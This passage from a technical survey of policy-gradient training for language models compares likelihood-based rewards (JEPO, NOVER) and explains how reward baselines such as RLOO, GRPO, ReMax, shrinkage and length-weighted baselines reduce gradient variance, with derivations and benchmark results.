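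*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5 models. The log-probability reward and the 0/1 reward both averaged 31.5% on seven maths and science benchmarks, while on four general benchmarks the log-probability reward scored 36.4% and the 0/1 reward 34.6%. All the tests used greedy decoding, so they would not have revealed worse performance under sampling.

In the runs with four samples, JEPO beat the log-probability reward by 3.5 to 6 points when answers were sampled. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile. That conclusion is reasonable for greedy decoding but less so if the model will sample its answers.

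### Shrinking reasoning on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained both models on two datasets of about 50,000 examples each, with no simple way to check answers. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers. Each entry below gives the perplexity of the reference answers, then the number of tokens in the written reasoning. The count includes formatting tokens, so empty reasoning has a length of 5.

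| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
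| Average log-probability | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |

As expected from the arithmetic, the models learned nothing about proofs when the reward was the raw probability. The log-probability reward improved perplexity, but only to the level of supervised training. It also nearly eliminated the reasoning, which left almost only the supervised part of the method. On proofs, Llama's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9.

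Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability rewards are the only kind that performs well everywhere. The evidence is clear against the raw probability but much weaker against the average token probability. Training with the average token probability gave a perplexity within 0.03 of the log-probability's on every long-answer dataset, and it lost less accuracy under sampling on the short-answer ones. Its perplexity on short answers was worse than the log-probability's, but still far better than with the checker. Perplexity was also the only measure of success on long answers, and how well a model predicts the reference text is a poor guide to whether its own proofs are correct.

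The reasoning seems to shrink because it initially makes the reference answer harder to predict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely. The starting model predicted proofs best when they followed the question directly. Training that compares responses to the same prompt therefore favours the shorter ones. On short maths answers the reasoning also became shorter at first, but its length recovered as the policy learned to use it.

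Attempts to prevent the collapse on long answers did not improve the results. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for every token below a minimum length both preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less likely. Another attempt used a warm start, which first trained the model to predict proofs after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to that of supervised training.

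Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. Useful long reasoning may take more training to learn, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. A model writing a long answer may also work things out internally as it writes, and so gain little from reasoning beforehand.

### Longer runs with JEPO

Tang and colleagues did get better results with JEPO than with supervised training on proofs from the same source. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and at both sizes JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood after the same number of passes through the data. The final likelihood was also higher. The reasoning evidently had not disappeared, and it tended to be a high-level outline of the proof.

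Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with 64 or 128 prompts in each batch instead of 8 and a learning rate 25 times lower. Any of these differences, or the size of the models, could explain why the reasoning survived. The comparison with supervised training also favors JEPO, which generates four pieces of reasoning for every proof and so uses far more computation for the same number of passes. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave supervised training as much computation as their warm-start runs, it did about as well. Tang and colleagues also measured only likelihood, because they considered generated proofs too hard to grade.

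In these runs, reducing the weight of the supervised part of the gradient to 0.01 slowed learning, and removing it left the 70-billion-parameter model at a worse final level. Small weights worked better on short maths answers, probably because a large weight lets the policy memorise answers regardless of the reasoning. This supports Zhou and colleagues' objection for short answers but not for long ones, because an outline omits most of a proof and the policy still has to learn how to write it.

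*NOVER* (2025) reports gains over supervised training in the quality of generated answers. Its reward starts from a modified perplexity,

exp(−Σ log p_t / (T·N)), with N = 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens)

and then depends only on how each response ranks among the samples for its prompt. Ranking avoids the problem of tiny rewards. The factor N also favours longer reasoning: with an average log-probability of −1.2, the modified perplexity is 1.44 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.19 after 400. This may help to prevent a collapse, though a separate bonus favours responses that achieve a lower perplexity with fewer tokens.

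Across seven datasets, including open questions, story writing and translation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.3% with *NOVER* and 38.9% with supervised training. The supervised baseline was weak on two of the three general reasoning datasets, where it scored below the untrained model.

### Combining likelihood with a checker

When a checker can verify only some of the answers in a dataset, likelihood can provide the reward for the rest. Tang and colleagues tested this on about 22,000 maths problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their checker couldn't verify. They used the ordinary 0/1 reward if any of the four responses to a problem passed the checker, and JEPO if none did. When a language model also judged the answers that the checker had rejected, the combination ended slightly ahead of training with the checker alone, especially on the unverifiable problems.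 When the checker alone scored the answers, the combination improved about as fast as checker-only training, while JEPO alone was slower.

Adding the two signals on every problem is less convincing. Yu and colleagues combined a rule-based check with the average token probability on maths data. This raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva, another maths and science test, from 50.0% to 49.0%. They argue for the combination on the grounds that if the right answer is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1. That is doubtful in maths, where a near miss can come from completely wrong reasoning.

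A sum of rewards can also credit a response for good reasoning and a good answer separately, even if the two don't agree. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* addresses this for a task where the model draws a box around an object in an image. It adds a reward that multiplies the likelihood of the reference answer by a score for how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one. This added reward is small when the reasoning makes the reference answer unlikely, even if the box is accurate.

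*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) judges correctness with a final check and uses likelihood only to decide which reasoning steps are worth keeping. It measures how much each step raises the average log-probability of the correct answer, giving no credit to steps that add no new information, and uses these gains to distribute a length penalty.

An independent check may matter more as models reason for longer. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) finds that after long reasoning, the probability of the reference answer distinguishes less well between good and bad attempts, and the rewards for attempts at the same prompt become more similar. The experiments by Zhou, Yu and Kwiatkowski and their colleagues capped training responses at limits ranging from about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so they provide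 little evidence about how these rewards behave on much longer reasoning.

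## What subtracting a baseline does to the gradient

With a baseline b, the REINFORCE gradient estimate from one sampled response is

g = (r(x,y) − b) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The choice of b can make these estimates much less noisy or, if it is a bad one, noisier.

### Why the average gradient stays the same

The baseline takes b·∇log π_θ(y|x) away from each estimate. For a fixed prompt, the average of this term is

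E[b · ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = b · Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇π_θ(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities in the sum cancel, which leaves the sum of their gradients. This equals the gradient of their sum, and that gradient is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ.

Williams proved in 1992 that this holds for the whole REINFORCE family, provided the baseline is independent of the sampled response given the prompt and the parameters. The baseline can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, change as the policy changes, or even be random. It can also use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, since the policy samples each response independently.

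The same argument applies to each token. Whatever tokens come before it, the probabilities of the next token sum to one. The baseline for a token can therefore depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token itself or anything after it.

The proof also assumes that the responses come from the current policy, or that exact probability ratios correct for sampling from an older one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the baseline term no longer averages to zero in general once the code caps those ratios.

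### When the baseline depends on the response

In the proof, b moves outside the sum because it is the same for every response. If b varies with the response, the subtracted term averages to Σ_y b(y)·∇π_θ(y|x), which is usually not zero. Training then follows the gradient of the average of r − b, treating b(y) as part of the reward.

Suppose response A has reward 0 and response B has reward 1. Subtracting a baseline of 0 for A and 0.5 for B halves the average gradient. Subtracting 0 for A and 2 for B reverses the gradient's sign, so training makes B, the better response, less likely.

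Using the average reward of responses of the same length as the baseline can cause a less obvious error. If longer responses to a prompt are more often correct, this baseline removes the incentive to write longer ones, because only reward differences between responses of equal length still affect training.

Some baselines that depend on the response being evaluated do little harm. Many algorithms use the average reward of all G responses to a prompt as the baseline, including the one being evaluated. Han and Hu show that this multiplies the gradient by (G−1)/G compared with averaging only the other responses. With 16 responses, the factor is 0.94, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

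### The variance with two responses

*ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) works out the variance for the two-response policy with a single parameter θ, where A has reward 0 and B has reward 1. If p is the probability of B, the score function is 1−p for B and −p for A.

With a baseline b, a sample of B gives the estimate (1−b)(1−p) and a sample of A gives b·p. Their average is p(1−p) for every b, as the proof requires. When a quantity has only two possible values, its variance is the product of their probabilities times the squared difference between them. Here the difference is 1−p−b, so

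variance = p(1−p) · (1−p−b)²

Without a baseline, b is 0 and the variance is p(1−p)³. With the expected reward as the baseline, b is p and the variance is p(1−p)(1−2p)². At p = 0.5, the variance is 0.0625 without the baseline and 0 with it.

Because the variance is zero, one sample gives the exact gradient. If the policy samples B, its advantage is 0.5 and its score is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.25. If it samples A, both numbers are −0.5 and the estimate is again 0.25. Making B more probable and making A less probable are the same change in θ. Without the baseline, the estimate is 0.5 for a sample of B and 0 for a sample of A, although a bad answer is just as informative as a good one in this example.

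Adding 10 to both rewards also raises the expected reward by 10, so the advantages stay the same and the variance is still 0. Without a baseline, this has the same effect as using b = −10 with the original rewards, and the variance rises to 0.25·10.5² ≈ 27.6.

Subtracting one constant for the whole dataset is a poor substitute for a separate baseline for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts have rewards of 0 and 1 and the other half have 10 and 11, with p = 0.5 on all of them. If the baseline is the dataset's average reward, 5.5, the gradient's variance is 6.25 for both kinds of prompt. Compared with using no baseline, that is lower for the prompts with rewards of 10 and 11, but 100 times as high for those with rewards of 0 and 1. A learned reward model has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so this can easily happen in RLHF.

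### When the expected reward adds noise

The expected reward is the usual baseline, but it isn't always a good one. The table gives the variance of a single-sample estimate for three values of p.

| Baseline | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1024 | 0.0625 | 0.0009 |
| None, with 10 added to both rewards | 18.7 | 27.6 | 9.2 |
| Expected reward | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| 1−p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

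At p = 0.9, subtracting the expected reward makes the gradient estimate's variance 64 times as large as using no baseline. The true gradient is 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, a sample of B, which occurs nine times out of ten, gives an estimate of 0.1·0.1 = 0.01, which is far too small. A sample of A gives (−0.9)·(−0.9) = 0.81, which is far too large. Without a baseline, the estimates are 0.1 for B and 0 for A, both fairly close to 0.09.

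The rare response A causes the extra variance because its score function is large, so any error in its advantage has a large effect on the gradient estimate. A baseline of 0.9, the expected reward, gives A an advantage of −0.9, while a baseline of 0 gives it an advantage of 0. Using the expected reward as the baseline produces higher variance than using no baseline when (1−2p)² > (1−p)², which is true whenever p is above 2/3.

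This is partly luck, because having no baseline is the same as using a baseline of zero, which happens to be close to the best value here. If a checker gave −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the variance at p = 0.9 would be 0.0729 without a baseline and 0.0576 after subtracting the expected reward. With these rewards, subtracting the expected reward would increase the variance only when the success rate p was below 1/3.

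### The variance-minimising baseline

In much of the early work on policy gradients, researchers chose the expected reward as the baseline by intuition. Williams (1992) found no basis in his analysis for preferring one baseline to another. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) reports that Richard Sutton proposed the average reward in 1984 without a mathematical argument, and that Peter Dayan found the best baseline for two actions in 1990. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) derives the best baseline for a much more general setting.

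Write s for the score function ∇log π_θ(y|x) and ‖s‖² for its squared length, the sum of the squares of its components. For a fixed prompt, the variance is

E[(r − b)² · ‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

The second term is the squared length of the true gradient, which does not depend on b. Expanding the first term gives

E[r²·‖s‖²] − 2b · E[r·‖s‖²] + b² · E[‖s‖²]

This is a quadratic in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

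b_opt = E[r·‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

The best baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared norm of each response's score function. A response with a larger score function contributes more noise, so the baseline should be closer to its reward.

In the two-response example, ‖s‖² is (1−p)² for B and p² for A. The numerator is p(1−p)² and the denominator is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p). The best baseline is their ratio, 1−p. This is also Dayan's result, which weights each response's reward by the probability of the *other* response. At p = 0.9 the best baseline is 0.1, and a sample of either response gives a gradient estimate of exactly 0.09.

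A single baseline value usually can't remove all the variance when there are more than two responses. Suppose a policy chooses among three equally likely responses with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and has a separate logit (an input to the softmax function that produces the probabilities) for each. All three score functions have the same length, so the best baseline is the expected reward, 1/3. It halves the variance, from 0.148 to 0.074. The remaining variance comes from the direction of the update, which varies because each sample directly provides the reward for only one response.

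Greensmith and colleagues also give the cost of using a different baseline:

variance(b) − variance(b_opt) = E[‖s‖²] · (b − b_opt)²

A baseline therefore reduces the gradient's variance only if it is closer to b_opt than zero is. In the two-response example with p = 0.9, any baseline between 0 and 0.2 reduces the variance, and any baseline outside that range increases it. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt adds the same constant to b_opt, so the lowest achievable variance does not depend on the reward model's offset.

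In a test problem with three states, Greensmith and colleagues found that gradients were more accurate with the expected-reward baseline than with no baseline, and most accurate with the optimal baseline.

### Why training rarely uses the exact optimum

Computing b_opt for a language model requires the length of each response's score function, a vector with one component for every parameter. Training code normally doesn't produce these vectors, because it sums the losses for many responses and runs one backward pass to compute the gradient of the total. Finding the lengths would require a separate gradient for each response, each gradient having billions of components.

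A baseline that varies from token to token requires even more computation. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the weights exactly would take a separate backward pass for every generated token, which it calls prohibitive. Responses in its experiments could be up to 8,192 tokens long. Li, Xu and colleagues, like others, replace the length of the score function with substitutes that are easier to compute, based on token probabilities or the number of tokens.

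Even with exact lengths, the formula averages over all possible responses, and the code has only a few samples. The weights also change after every policy update. Estimation error would therefore remove some of the theoretical advantage.

In principle, using a different baseline for each parameter could reduce the gradient's variance further. Williams's formulation allows this, and the proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged applies to each component separately. But it would mean estimating billions of baselines from the same few samples.

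### Why the expected reward usually comes close

The best baseline differs from the expected reward by

b_opt − E[r] = Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / E[‖s‖²]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The gap is zero if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. Greensmith and colleagues accordingly call the expected reward a good choice when the two are nearly independent.

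The two-response example is an extreme case. At p = 0.9, the squared score of the wrong response is 81 times that of the right one, because a single right response has 90% of the probability. A language model that solves a problem 90% of the time usually spreads that probability over a huge number of correct solutions. The score function of each solution combines the scores of hundreds or thousands of token choices, many of which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

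Suppose wrong solutions have, on average, twice the squared score length of correct ones. With a 90% success rate, the best baseline is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1·2) ≈ 0.82. Using the expected reward of 0.9 instead achieves 99% of the best baseline's variance reduction. The expected reward would be worse than no baseline only if the average squared score length of wrong solutions were more than 11 times that of correct ones.

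Weaver and Tao have a related result for an agent that keeps acting and receives a reward at every step. Their algorithm multiplies each action's score function by the sum of later rewards, with a discount factor γ that gives less weight to more distant ones. They show that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. Most of the rewards in the sum then come long after the action, when the action has almost no influence on them, so they are nearly independent of its score function. In their three-state test, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and almost equal to it at γ = 0.99. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model that receives one reward at the end of a response.

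The argument for using the expected reward as the baseline in language models is therefore plausible but unproven. Li and colleagues estimated squared score lengths from token probabilities and found large differences between responses to the same prompt. These differences affect the choice of baseline only to the extent that they correlate with reward, and that correlation may vary by task.

### Baselines as control variates

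Statisticians use the same idea under the name control variates. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity f, they subtract another quantity φ whose average they already know, then add that average back. The result has the right average, and its variance is

Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2·Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ)

Greensmith and colleagues treat a baseline as a control variate, with f = r·s and φ = b·s. The average of φ is known to be zero, so nothing needs to be added back after subtracting it from f. The subtraction lowers the variance if the two are correlated strongly enough. In the two-response example at p = 0.5 and b = 0.5, f is 0.5 for B and 0 for A, while φ is 0.25 for B and −0.25 for A. Both are 0.5 higher for B than for A, so their difference is always 0.25.

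This also suggests how to use a term that does depend on the response: subtract it, then add back its average effect on the gradient. Pan and colleagues train a network to predict both the expected reward and the advantage of each possible next token, meaning how much choosing that token would raise or lower the expected reward. For each token they subtract the predicted advantages along with the baseline, then add

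Σ_a Â(a) · ∇π_θ(a)

where the sum runs over every possible token a at that position and Â(a) is its predicted advantage. The sum is practical because the policy already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The same sum over whole responses would be impossible.

With perfect predictions, this method removes all the noise from the two-response example at every value of p. The predicted expected reward and advantage add up to the actual reward, so the sampled part of the estimate is zero. The sum that the method adds to the sampled part is p(1−p), which is the true gradient. Bad predictions can increase the noise, but the average gradient is still correct.

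The gains in real language models are smaller. Pan and colleagues measured gradient variance for three Qwen3 models on maths problems, using 4,096 sampled responses. Using the network's prediction of the expected reward as the baseline reduced the variance by about 30%. Averaging over N independent samples divides the variance by N, so getting the same reduction from sampling alone would take about 43% more responses. The predicted advantages reduced the variance further for two of the models, but not for the third, where the network made a few extreme errors. The rewards came from an automatic checker, so a baseline had no large offset to remove. A baseline could reduce the variance far more with a reward model whose scores are far from zero.

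Lower noise can make a large difference to training. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 53.2% on the MATH500 benchmark after training with Pan and colleagues' method and 29.5% after plain REINFORCE. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.5% and 75.5%. Both methods estimate the same gradient on average, so the difference in noise most likely explains the difference in scores.

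Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found a similar benefit with a much simpler baseline. They trained a small GPT-2 model to use the word "amazing", which originally appeared in about one in 10,000 of its texts. Their method matches a target distribution instead of maximising a reward, but its gradient also multiplies a number by the score function. Their baseline was the average of that number. With batches of 256 texts, the word appeared in half of the model's outputs after about a million samples with the baseline, and never reached that level without it. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, reaching that level took four million samples, so smaller batches were more efficient once the baseline had reduced the noise.

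## Baselines computed from sampled answers

The expected reward is usually a good baseline, and the simplest way to estimate it is to use the rewards of a few sampled responses.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and an automatic checker accepts one of them. The leave-one-out mean and the group mean depend only on these eight rewards. For the other baselines in the table, suppose also that rewards in the rest of the batch average 0.5 and that each wrong answer is twice as long as the correct one.

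| Baseline | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batch average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward of the greedy response, if it is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of the greedy response, if it is right | 0 | −1 |
| Mean of the other seven (leave-one-out) | 1 | −0.143 |
| Mean of all eight (group mean) | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| Leave-one-out, shrunk 20% towards the batch average | 0.9 | −0.214 |
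| Mean of all eight, weighted by length | 0.933 | −0.067 |

### One average for all prompts

The baseline that takes the least computation is a running average of all rewards so far in training, which Ahmadian and colleagues used in their simplest method. It works with one response per prompt and needs no extra network. The average of the current batch takes just as little computation, and Lambert computes it in one line of code in *Lecture 4*.

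Neither average accounts for a prompt's difficulty. The example problem is harder than most, so the batch average gives every wrong answer a large negative advantage, even though the policy usually gets this problem wrong. This makes each update noisier, especially with a learned reward model, whose scores are offset by a different amount for each prompt.

### ReMax

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the reward of the policy's greedy response to each prompt as the baseline for that prompt. Greedy decoding usually gives a likely response, though not always the most likely one. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the parameters, so subtracting its reward leaves the average gradient unchanged.

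With a learned reward model, ReMax removes the prompt's offset completely, because both scores contain it. It is less suited to 0/1 rewards, where the baseline can only be 0 or 1. If the policy solves a problem half the time, both values are 0.5 away from the expected reward. The average squared advantage is then 0.5, the same as without a baseline. Using the exact expected reward as the baseline would reduce it to 0.25.

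ReMax also has to generate and score one more response per prompt, which it doesn't train on.

### Leave-one-out and the group mean

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and trains on all of them. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Sampling several responses per prompt takes longer than sampling one, but each response also helps estimate the baseline for the others.

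Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes each response's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including that response, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division.

A baseline that includes the response's own reward breaks the independence condition, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, accordingly call the resulting gradient biased. But the bias only changes the gradient's length. Let R_i be the reward of response i and M the mean of all G rewards. The other rewards add up to G·M − R_i, so the leave-one-out advantage is

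R_i − (G·M − R_i)/(G−1) = [(G−1)·R_i − G·M + R_i]/(G−1) = G/(G−1) · (R_i − M)

The group-mean advantage, R_i − M, is therefore (G−1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. In the example, where G = 8, leave-one-out advantages of 1 and −1/7 become group-mean advantages of 0.875 and −0.125. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so it doesn't change the gradient's direction. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO and Dr. GRPO are practically the same algorithm.

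The factor does matter in two situations. If prompts have different numbers of responses, the group mean gives less weight to prompts with small groups. And if the KL penalty is in the loss, the factor shrinks only the reward's part of the gradient, which has the same effect as multiplying β by G/(G−1). This raises the effective β by 14% for groups of eight and doubles it for groups of two.

Leave-one-out can fail when the objective is the best reward among K samples instead of the average reward. Takashiro and colleagues study an estimator for this objective that scores each response by how much it improves on the best of K−1 others. A response's own reward then affects the other responses' scores, so the average of those scores is not an independent baseline. Their leave-two-out baseline fixes this by recalculating every other response's score without the response being evaluated.

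### Shrinkage baselines

The mean of a few rewards is a noisy estimate of the expected reward. By Han and Hu's variance formulas, a leave-one-out baseline raises the gradient variance by a fraction of about 1/(G−1) compared with using the exact expected reward, where G is the group size. This assumes that the squared length of the score function is unrelated to reward and that the true gradient is small compared with the noise. The variance roughly doubles for groups of two, and rises by about a third for groups of four and a seventh for groups of eight.

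Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, reduce this error by borrowing information from other prompts. They took the idea from a result that Charles Stein published in the 1950s. When someone estimates three or more averages from normally distributed data, pulling the estimates towards a common value lowers their total expected squared error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. Rewards of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive a separate formula for policy gradients. Their baseline for a response is

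b = (1 − λ) · (mean of the other responses to the prompt) + λ · (mean over the other prompts)

For n prompts with m responses each, the best weight is

λ = (n−1)/n · v/(v + s)

where v is the average variance of the rewards within a prompt, divided by m−1, and s is the variance of the expected reward across prompts. The weight is large when the groups are small or the prompts are similar in difficulty. It shrinks towards zero as the groups grow.

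Suppose a batch has 64 prompts, and the policy solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The variance within each prompt is 0.16 and s is 0.09. The best λ is 0.63 with two responses per prompt, 0.37 with four and 0.20 with eight. If the problem in the opening example is one of the hard ones, its exact advantages are 0.8 for the correct answer and −0.2 for each wrong one. The shrunk advantages of 0.9 and −0.214 are closer to these than the leave-one-out advantages of 1 and −0.143.

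The shrunk baseline is a biased estimate of a prompt's expected reward, but the gradient stays unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the response it applies to. Zeng and colleagues ensure this by leaving the response's own reward out of both means and estimating λ from the other prompts in the batch. The method has no setting to tune and adds almost no computation.

### Length-weighted baselines

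The baseline that minimises variance weights each reward by the squared length of the response's score function. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, replace this length, which is expensive to compute, with the number of tokens. Their method, OPO, uses

b = Σ l_i·R_i / Σ l_i

where l_i is the number of tokens in response i. In the example, the correct answer makes up one-fifteenth of the total length, so the baseline is 0.067 instead of the group mean of 0.125.

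The score function of a response is the sum of the score functions of its tokens. If the tokens' score functions are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the sum is the sum of their squared lengths. If they also have the same average squared length, the average squared length of the response's score function grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Hao and colleagues assume both conditions without testing them. The second condition is doubtful, because a token that the policy was almost certain to choose has a score function near zero, and some responses contain many more such tokens than others.

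Han and Hu also expect longer responses to have score functions with larger norms. Since length often correlates with reward, they argue that the mean reward may be far from the best baseline. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time and its wrong answers are twice as long as its correct ones. Under OPO's assumption, the best baseline is then 0.33, and using the expected reward of 0.5 instead raises the variance by about 12%. This increase is modest, but it would be larger if the lengths differed more.

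OPO's weighted mean includes the response's own reward, which introduces a small bias. Unlike the group mean's bias, this one can change the gradient's direction. It shrinks as the group grows, and leaving the response out of its own baseline would remove it.

### Measured reductions in variance

Zeng and colleagues tracked gradient variance during training in four experiments with different models. The shrinkage baseline lowered the variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% compared with RLOO.

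The largest of these reductions is more than a better baseline should achieve. In the 64-prompt example with four responses each, shrinkage lowers the baseline's mean squared error by 37% but the gradient variance by only about 9%, because most of the noise comes from the responses themselves. On the same assumptions as before, even the exact expected reward would lower RLOO's variance by only a quarter with four responses and by half with two. Zeng and colleagues compared separate training runs whose policies gradually diverged, which probably explains part of the gap. They also used saved copies of the policy to compare updates with gradients estimated from a very large number of samples, and the shrinkage baseline gave the more accurate updates in that test too.

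Takashiro and colleagues report that adding their leave-two-out baseline reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4% when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths. They compared it with using scores that had no baseline and could never be negative, so there was much more noise to remove. Hao and colleagues did not measure gradient variance, so there is no direct evidence that OPO lowers it.

### The case for simple methods in RLHF

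In 2024, when PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that much simpler methods worked better. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and they trained Llama-7B on the dialogues. For each combination of dataset and starting model, all the reinforcement-learning methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with reference texts from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

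| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Even REINFORCE with a running average beat PPO in all three settings. It also did slightly better than the token-level method, which requires training a critic.

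A further experiment tested whether reducing variance in PPO was worth the bias it introduced. PPO has a setting, λ (unrelated to the shrinkage weight), that controls how it estimates advantages. At λ = 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed each token, which gives the noisiest estimates but no bias. Lower values rely more on the critic's predictions, which reduces the noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. With Llama on the dialogue data, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0).

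This is good evidence that a biased gradient can do more harm than a noisy one when the policy starts from a well-trained model. Noise may still do harm, though. RLOO with two responses scored 3.5 to 9.7 points higher than the running average, and its more accurate baseline is a likely reason, although sampling more responses per prompt may also have helped. Going from two responses to four made little difference on average.

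The comparison with PPO is less convincing for Llama. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. The gap of 32 points therefore probably overstates the advantage of simpler methods, but PPO also did worse on summaries, by 10 points. Ahmadian and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers or study over-optimisation of the reward model.

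### Later comparisons of accuracy

Comparisons between the simpler methods have since found small differences. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using six baselines with five random seeds each. The shrinkage baseline had the highest accuracy at every group size, with 55.2% for two responses per prompt, 57.3% for four and 58.9% for eight. The best of the other five reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. Baselines averaged over the whole batch did relatively well with two responses, while RLOO and GRPO did better with eight. ReMax was never among the top three.

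On harder maths problems, with four responses per prompt, shrinkage improved on RLOO's accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.5%. On logic puzzles the gain was 4.8% to 15.2%.

Zeng and colleagues also ran one RLHF experiment, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 179,000 prompts. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rate rose from 26.2% before training to 55.3% with RLOO and 56.7% with shrinkage. On a creative-writing version, it rose from 5.2% to 20.2% with RLOO and 23.4% with shrinkage. Most of the improvement came from RLHF itself, and the better baseline added a smaller amount.

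OPO's gains over GRPO are smaller still. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, single-answer accuracy was 95.3% with OPO and 95.1% with GRPO on MATH-500, 68.5% and 68.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, and 50.0% and 50.2% on the 2025 one. OPO had a clearer lead when only one of 16 attempts had to be correct, with 85.3% against 81.3% on AIME 2025. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OPO's length weighting. In a separate experiment, GRPO's single-answer accuracy was 0.9 to 2.2 points higher when every update used fresh responses than when each batch was reused for two updates.

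For the best-of-K objective, Takashiro and colleagues found that their baseline raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts. The relative gain was 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Centring the score function

All these baselines rely on the score function averaging to zero, which is only true if the responses come from the policy being trained. Large runs usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters, and the generating program often uses an older or compressed copy of the policy.

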